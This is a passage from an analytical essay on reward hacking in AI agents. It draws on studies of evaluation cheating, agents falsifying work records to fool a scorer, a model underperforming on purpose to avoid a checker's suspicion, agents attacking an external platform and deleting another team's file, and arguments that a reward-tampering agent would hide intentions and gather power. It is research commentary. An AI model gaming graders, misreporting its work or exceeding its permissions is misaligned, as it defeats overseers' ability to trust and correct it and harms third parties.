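In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four language models into a text version of the tomato garden. The prompts contained the grid and the available moves, but no information about the goal or the reward.

| Model | Score for how the plants looked (maximum about 55) | Score for how they were (maximum about 15) |
|---|---|---|
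| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao take the gap between the scores as a sign that the GPT models exploited their observations. But GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the apparent reward available, whereas an agent trying to use the bucket would have gone to it and stayed there. A model moving around the grid without instructions might spend some time on that square by accident. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in another of these small worlds, a boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from not knowing what it was supposed to do.

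Good behaviour was sometimes also accidental. In a world that tests whether agents resist an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect safety score because it mistook the switch for a collectable item and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the boat race, where crossing an arrow in the right direction earns reward. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. They never completed a lap during training, so they had no experience of the race to compare with this trick and can't be said to have preferred the trick. Unlike AIXI, which considers every possible course of action, a trained agent learns only from those it tries.

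### Falsified scores and other cheating

Language models that write and run programs can sometimes interfere with the program that scores them. Carson Denison and colleagues investigated this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), and Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training (November 2025). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites both in warning that a model that pursues reward might eventually try to seize control of the reward process. It also cites MacDiarmid's study as evidence that training a model on obvious reward hacks makes it misbehave more in situations unlike its training. Developers can partly prevent this with inoculation prompting, which brings their instructions closer to what the training rewards. The same hack may teach a model different things depending on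 whether its instructions permitted it.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that denied cheating may have been hiding it, but it may also not have regarded its actions as cheating, or may have described them inaccurately.

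Clear instructions remove some of this ambiguity. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they properly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and they can hardly have thought it was allowed. But the reduction doesn't show that the other models cared about solving the tasks honestly. The strictest instructions said that cheating would mean automatic failure, so even a model whose only goal was to pass had a reason to stop.

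Much of this cheating also involved no falsification. A model that looks up a published solution has accurate percepts and hands in a correct answer, though one it didn't work out. Some of the behaviour recorded in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests launched in December 2026, is similar. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and explains that Gray Swan counts both overstepping a boundary and tampering with the scorer as cheating. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. It did free up the space and had no false picture of the world; its fault was carelessness about other people, or perhaps ignorance. The rates are useful for choosing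 a model, but they don't measure how many models would use a delusion box.

Some cheating may be imitation rather than an attempt to get a high score. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. This is consistent with seeking a high score, since the accepted cheat showed that cheating works. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which should have deterred an agent seeking a high score. Imitation explains this better, although some agents may have expected the next reviewer to be more lenient.

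### What the checker sees

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

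The agents had little need to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers anyway. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check the records of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to falsify the records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and METR thinks the answers alone would have passed.

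These agents knowingly falsified what the checker saw. Their recorded reasoning discusses how to deceive the scorer, and many recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. The tomato agents responded to rewards they had received, whereas these agents made great efforts because of a check that they wrongly believed existed. They also needed an accurate picture of the scorer to fool it, so blocking their own view would have undermined the deception.

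It is less clear that each agent wanted a high score for itself. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. This may be partly because some thought they had already spoiled their records and had little left to lose. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records, so its account of the motives is less certain than its account of the events.

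Højmark and colleagues describe another case from an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission, but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up part of its score to avoid a checker's suspicion, which it would not have done if it were simply maximising its score on that task.

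### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues a high score and one that follows its developers' intentions will behave identically as long as the grader, the process that scores them, rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed models' beliefs about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

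Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, in a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
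|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. The late version instead followed the grader, by a margin of 78 percentage points compared with 16 for the early one. In a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one. A tester who saw only the column with the 9% would have judged the late version the more honest of the two.

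The pattern also appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership and an invented European law. Its choices between the other parties changed much less, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents said.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified all three correctly. In three other settings, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because it had learned its role least well. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat shifted towards the grader by an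 average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave shifts of 15 and 2 points.

The experiment is good evidence that training made this model more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, but it does not show why the model tries to please the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Their results apply only to the situations they tested, and other models might respond differently after safety training.

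### What behaviour can reveal

We learn more about an agent's values from how it responds to changed circumstances than from how often it cheats. If changing only its beliefs about the grader makes it break a promise, those beliefs are part of the reason. A single act of cheating could come from a desire for the score, a misunderstanding, imitation or a habit that training happened to reinforce. Training with reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, as the later section on what carries over from people discusses.

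Capable models may also recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, partly because a model might take such a statement as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 took it as a test and wrote its program in the style the user preferred. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested leaving deliberate weaknesses in an environment to catch agents that exploit them, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap. After its cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment, and added a test task with no legitimate solution.

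Researchers can study a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This suggests that the representation influenced what the model did, which awareness alone would not show.

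| Study | What the agents falsified | Whether they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | Their percepts | Probably not |
| *Satisfied, Not Solving* | An internal need signal | No evidence that they did |
| Çağatan and Zhao (tomatoes) | Their percepts, at least some of the time | Unclear, since they had no stated goal |
| Vaid | The result of an automated check | Unclear |
| METR | The checker's view | Yes, according to their reasoning |
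| Højmark and colleagues (promise test) | No percept or score, but they broke a promise | Often, according to their reasoning |

None of these studies includes the case Ring and Orseau analysed, in which an agent knows that its percepts will be false and chooses them anyway. The agents that falsified their own percepts show little sign of understanding what they were doing, and the agents that clearly understood were deceiving someone else.

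A model that pursues a grader's approval might even have a world-based utility function, because the grader's verdict is a fact about the world. Such a model would have the wrong goal from its developers' point of view, but a false message that it had passed would not satisfy it. An experimenter could test whether a model cares about the verdict or only about the message by offering it a choice between a real pass that it will never hear about and a convincing false report of one. Arrieta and Bolte gave people a similar choice on Alex's behalf, with the genuine and fake notes, but none of the experiments described here has given it to a trained agent.

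## What carries over from people to reward-driven agents

The experience machine can help readers see why an agent with percept-based utility has no objection to false percepts. This illustration needs only an imaginary person who cares about nothing except how life feels, so it works whatever real people are like. Someone writing about artificial agents can also use the experience machine as a precedent, arguing that because most people turn down Nozick's original offer, there is some reason to expect agents trained with reward to turn down false percepts. That argument depends on why real people refuse and on whether their reasons could apply to a trained agent.

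### The person and the agent compared

Everitt and Hutter's footnote about Nozick relies on a structural similarity between mental state theories and percept-based utility. In both, a fake friend or diamond counts as much as a real one if the fake is good enough. The match isn't exact. Two afternoons that differ only by a sound too faint to notice feel the same, but a utility function that takes the whole history as input could rank one above the other.

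The question of what is good for someone doesn't carry over, because a utility function only describes what an agent pursues. Most of us would say that Silverstein's smokers have chosen badly, but an AIXI that spends eternity using the delusion box has succeeded by the only standard in its definition. Anyone who thinks it has missed something must first show that things can go well or badly for it.

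An agent's reward need not be felt as pleasure, and the experiments on wanting and liking suggest that reward and pleasure may be separate in people too. People who refuse the machine are turning down pleasant experiences, which may not be the same as turning down whatever functions as reward in the brain. In a slide presentation on this question, de Font Reaulx sets out two demands on reward that are hard to meet together. Reward has to be simple enough to correspond to inborn signals that update the learner, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. AIXI's reward meets the second demand by definition, but the signals that drive learning in people could be quite different from what people try to achieve.

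Status quo bias doesn't carry over to an ideal agent either. Suppose a person values an ordinary life at 100 and life in the machine at 150, but adds 60 to whichever life she already has. She stays out, because 160 is more than 150. An agent with the same values but without the added 60 goes in. So when status quo bias explains why a person refuses the machine, her refusal is no reason to expect an ideal agent to refuse. This follows from the definition of expected utility, but trained agents aren't ideal and might pick up something like the bias from human writing.

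Designers could also build caution into an agent. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* describes a pessimistic agent that considers many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome any reasonably plausible model predicts. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act instead. Such an agent would probably leave an unfamiliar delusion box alone. Weijers tried to remove the preference for the familiar from his surveys, but a designer might want an agent to have it.

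People who refuse the machine judge it by the values they have now. AIXI also judges every plan by its present utility function, even though that function is about future percepts. A parent who refuses has present values about the world, such as wanting her children to be safe and not merely to believe that they are. She and AIXI might both correctly predict that they would have no complaints once inside, but only AIXI would enter for that reason.

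People who use Nozick's machine have to forget they are in the tank because many of their pleasures depend on false beliefs. It would be hard to take pride in writing a novel while knowing that a machine was simulating it. A reward-seeking agent doesn't need to forget, because a reward of 1 is worth the same to it whatever it believes. If some people refuse the machine because they hate being deceived, that reason doesn't apply to such an agent.

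An agent that remembers the box may also have to defend it. Nozick lets his users leave the machine's upkeep to others, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent planning to tamper with its reward would expect people to shut it down if they found out. It would therefore have reason to hide its intentions and gather power until it could tamper safely.

### Learning from reward without seeking it

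AIXI pursues reward because Hutter defined it that way, but a trained agent pursues whatever its training led it to pursue, so evidence from people is more relevant to trained agents. Human brains learn partly from reward signals, yet many people care about things they will never perceive, including whether a stranger's books contain genuine notes. If people came to care about such things by learning from reward, then learning from reward doesn't have to produce an agent that seeks reward.

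Alex Turner makes this case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. His main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the shop was nearby or looking forward to seeing the friends. Those thoughts were mostly about shops, friends and pizza, so the person becomes more inclined to act on similar thoughts. Someone who had been thinking about activating their reward circuitry would come to care more about reward, but few people think about that beforehand.

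Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. By the time the robot understands what the button does, it already wants the trash put away. It can predict that if it seized the button, each press would make it more likely to press again, and it would stop collecting trash. That outcome is bad by its present values, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people usually refuse to wirehead for the same reason. Someone who has come to care about dogs can foresee that wireheading would lead them to neglect the dogs, much as Hibbard foresaw what methamphetamine would do to his marriage.

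Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it will eventually produce agents that want reward, because it equally favours anything that reliably goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. He adds that natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people don't care mainly about doing so.

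Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that an algorithm with this guarantee could turn its user into a drug addict, since it would send them across the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. The proofs require the learner to explore far more thoroughly than any real agent could, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward but doubts that trained systems are becoming more like AIXI. He also limits his argument to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without planning ahead for reward.

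Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope treat people as the best available evidence of how an intelligent learner forms values. A person's genes can't contain a description of their future spouse and children, so the inborn reward signals must be fairly crude, but people still come to love those particular individuals. Some learning process must therefore lead from crude rewards to values about the world, even if nobody can yet say how it works. People who find this persuasive compare it to flight, where the aerodynamics that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft, even though no bird can lift a ton.

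### Innate drives, access and addiction

Critics of Turner and Pope reply that parents love their children because that instinct helped their ancestors' children survive, and that no AI will have such a history. Turner answers that this explains how people came to have a certain kind of brain but not how that brain produces love, and that engineers might copy the process without repeating the history. This is a fair answer, but there could be a lot to copy. If human affection depends on dozens of inborn responses to faces, crying and loneliness, then an agent that has learned only from test scores resembles people only in that it learns from reward, and that similarity may not be the one that matters.

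People may also leave their reward systems alone because they can't reach them. Yampolskiy observes that people and higher animals don't normally have direct access to their own neurological machinery. He expects that hiding an artificial agent's reward function would work while the agent is fairly weak, but that a superintelligent agent would break through the protection or get somebody else to do it. On this view, we can't infer people's values from the fact that few of them wirehead, because few have the opportunity. The surveys are evidence against this as a complete explanation, because many people refuse the opportunity even when asked to imagine having it.

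Everitt and colleagues argue that people can easily see how tampering would increase an agent's reward, so there is no principled reason an advanced learner couldn't see it too. Turner would presumably agree, since his robot understands exactly what the button does and still doesn't want to press it.

Addiction is harder for Turner to explain away. He admits that some people strongly value reward for its own sake, and considers this the best remaining evidence that agents might. But addiction also fits his account of learning, since each dose strengthens the decision that led to it. He therefore advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do, as one would keep cocaine out of a baby's crib. An agent that presses buttons at random early in its training may become attached to the reward button before it has other values to protect. Addicts are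 also a poor model for AIXI, because they often want to stop, and AIXI has no goal besides reward that could give it a reason to stop.

Turner makes another concession in a footnote. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's learning signal, so choosing the pleasure isn't quite choosing reward. But it suggests that people might accept an experience machine for meals even if they would refuse one for friendships.

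### The magic box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have an incentive to interfere with its reward, even if the people providing the reward made no mistakes. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explained the argument using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. So far the two numbers have always been equal.

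The agent can find out which explanation is right by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. An agent that wants as much reward as possible will then try to control the camera's input. No observation could convince it that this was a mistake, since the reward always matches that input.

The argument depends on five assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty. It must initially find the camera explanation reasonably plausible and be able to test it without giving up much. Finally, it must be able to take control of its reward even when people try to stop it. Cohen designed his pessimistic agent to violate the assumption about rational planning.

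Whether the agent runs the test depends heavily on the probability it initially gives the camera explanation. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.6 per step honestly, could get 1 by controlling the camera, and has a million steps left. The test takes one step, so the agent gives up at most 0.6 by running it. If the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 1%, the expected gain from the test is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 4,000. If it gives that explanation a probability of one in a billion, the expected gain is 0.0004, so it won't run the test. (This leaves out the effort and danger of seizing control.) Cohen thinks a chess program would be in the second situation, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and some engineers.

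An agent that gained control would keep trying to make its position safer. Cohen says it would try to cut its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, for example by building a defence against comets, because its goal includes no point at which to stop.

When asked about Turner's essay, Cohen said the disagreement was partly about words. Where one person might say that an agent simply wants to win at chess, Cohen would say it is convinced that its reward comes from winning. In his terms, Turner's robot is so sure that trash is what matters that it never seriously considers the button. Cohen doubts that very capable agents will be so sure. If the star that gives reward has always been at the right-hand edge of the screen, a good player who finds it on the left will consider both going right and going to the star. An agent that must work out its goal in each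 new game has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about that goal, and it may be able to tamper with that observation.

People seem able to learn this way without becoming reward-seekers. A new employee learns what the job requires from praise and criticism, and changes her mind when the praise stops, but she seldom concludes that praise is the purpose of her life. Her other values survive because she doesn't treat her manager's reactions as evidence about everything. The agent in Cohen's argument has no other values, since it starts out wanting whatever its reward indicates. Cohen's argument is therefore about what such an agent would do, while Turner's is about whether training produces one.

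Feedback can still corrupt people. Yampolskiy mentions teachers who helped their students cheat once their pay depended on test results. But the teachers wanted money before anyone tied it to the tests. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, objected to a similar comparison in work on reward hacking because the people in it already want money, whereas an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is only updated by it.

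Cohen also responded to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection is slow and can only act on what has happened, so it hasn't yet adapted people to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such situations in advance and correct the agent's behaviour in them. This answers Turner's point about genes, but not his point about pizza, which concerns what a brain learns in one lifetime. Cohen's only reply to that is to ask whether an agent could become far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it. The example of people doesn't help answer this question, because people are not especially good at obtaining reward.

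### How much the human evidence can support

The value of people as a precedent depends on which explanation of their behaviour is correct.

| Why people might not pursue reward above all | Effect on the precedent |
|---|---|
| They learned to value the world partly from reward | Strengthens it, since agents could learn to do the same |
| They prefer what is familiar, or fear the machine | Weakens it, unless agents acquire similar biases |
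| They can't reach their own reward systems | Weakens it for any agent that can |
| Inborn drives attach them to other people | Weakens it, unless designers supply something similar |
| They aren't very good at maximizing reward | Weakens it for more capable agents |

Several of these explanations could be partly true, and how much that matters depends on what the precedent is supposed to show. Some people who learned from reward and care about the world for its own sake are enough to refute the claim that learning from reward always produces reward-seekers. In Weijers's survey, 84% of students refused Nozick's 1974 offer. Even if bias, fear and misunderstanding accounted for three quarters of those refusals, about one student in five would still have refused for some other reason.

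People are weak evidence about what most trained agents will be like. Billions of people have brains of nearly the same design, so for this purpose they are closer to one example of a learning system than to billions. Similarly, if only one kind of aircraft had ever flown, its safety record would show that safe flight was possible but would be little help in predicting how safe the next design would be.

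### Whether training produces reward-seekers

As language models began to exploit flaws in their tests more often, people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied that the models are mostly finding unintended ways to pass, which doesn't require any interest in the reward signal itself. In the experiments by Denison and colleagues, for example, a model that had learned to exploit easier loopholes rewrote its own reward function in far fewer than 1% of trials. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system that prefers reward to completing its task more than 70% of the time across varied situations.

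Turner did withdraw one argument for treating people as a good precedent. Children love their parents long before they hear about the brain's reward system, so their values are already in place when they learn that they could pursue reward instead. Turner had expected AI systems to develop in the same order. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about imaginary AIs that crave it, before its training with reward begins, so that later training can strengthen the idea from the start. He now thinks that models that pursue reward directly are more likely than he thought in 2022.

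The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees with Turner more fundamentally. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he argues that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Even a simple algorithm such as PPO might produce a network that has learned to plan, and its goal could be reward. In that case, Turner couldn't defend his claim by restricting it to simple algorithms.

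*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why the two sides can look at the same behaviour and disagree. Training strengthens whatever inside a model leads to highly rewarded behaviour. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests and for a good rating from another model could earn the maximum because it wants reward. It could also earn it because it wants something in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips, and behaves well to keep its influence until then. Or it might have several narrower motives, one for passing tests and another for pleasing the rater, which together produce the same behaviour.

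Since all three agents do equally well, something other than the reward must determine which one training produces. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler to represent than a collection of motives. Habits suited to particular situations need less thought. There are also many more possible long-term goals than goals close to reward. These considerations favour different agents, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves.

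People look most like the agent with a collection of motives, since they eat pizza largely for the pleasure and look after their children for the children's sake. If training produces agents of this kind, people are a fairly good precedent for them. But the essay predicts that such collections will become less likely as training becomes more varied. An agent that has no motive suited to an unfamiliar task will do better if it considers what would earn reward, and training will strengthen that habit. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few motives might be enough.

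Language models could also pick up people's attitudes more directly, because they first learn to imitate human writing. They may turn down an experience machine because people do, and for the same mixture of good and bad reasons. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would prefer developers to stick to imitation, since an accurate imitator of people won't do what no person has ever done. The behavioural selection essay says imitation still strongly influences current models, but predicts that this influence will fade as developers train them harder with reward.

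A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the original left out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. This matters for a comparison with Nozick because he asks for a considered choice. A person who notices that she craves applause can decide that she doesn't want to live for it. An AI with mixed motives might reject its interest in reward in the same way, or it might decide that reward was what it had wanted all along.

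The AI safety organization Redwood Research doubts that reward is the most likely target even among simple goals. Its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes an influence-seeker, which wants to be the model that developers keep and use, and would give up reward for that. The essay finds signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls their misbehaviour somewhat incoherent but increasingly typical of this family of motives. The experiment in which a late version of o3 followed its grader much more closely than an early version did also suggests such motives, though wanting a grader's approval isn't the same as wanting a high reward number.

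*Fitness-Seekers* also proposes what it calls an honest test, which is close to Nozick's offer but made to an AI. Developers would put a model in an isolated container, really give it full control over its own training, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its present reward should accept, even if it expected the developers to withdraw it afterwards.

A model's refusal would be as hard to interpret as a person's refusal of the experience machine. The model might not believe the offer, just as some survey respondents doubt that the machine will work. An influence-seeking model would refuse in order to stay in use, whether or not it cared about its task. And if developers trained models to refuse, the models might learn only to distrust such offers.
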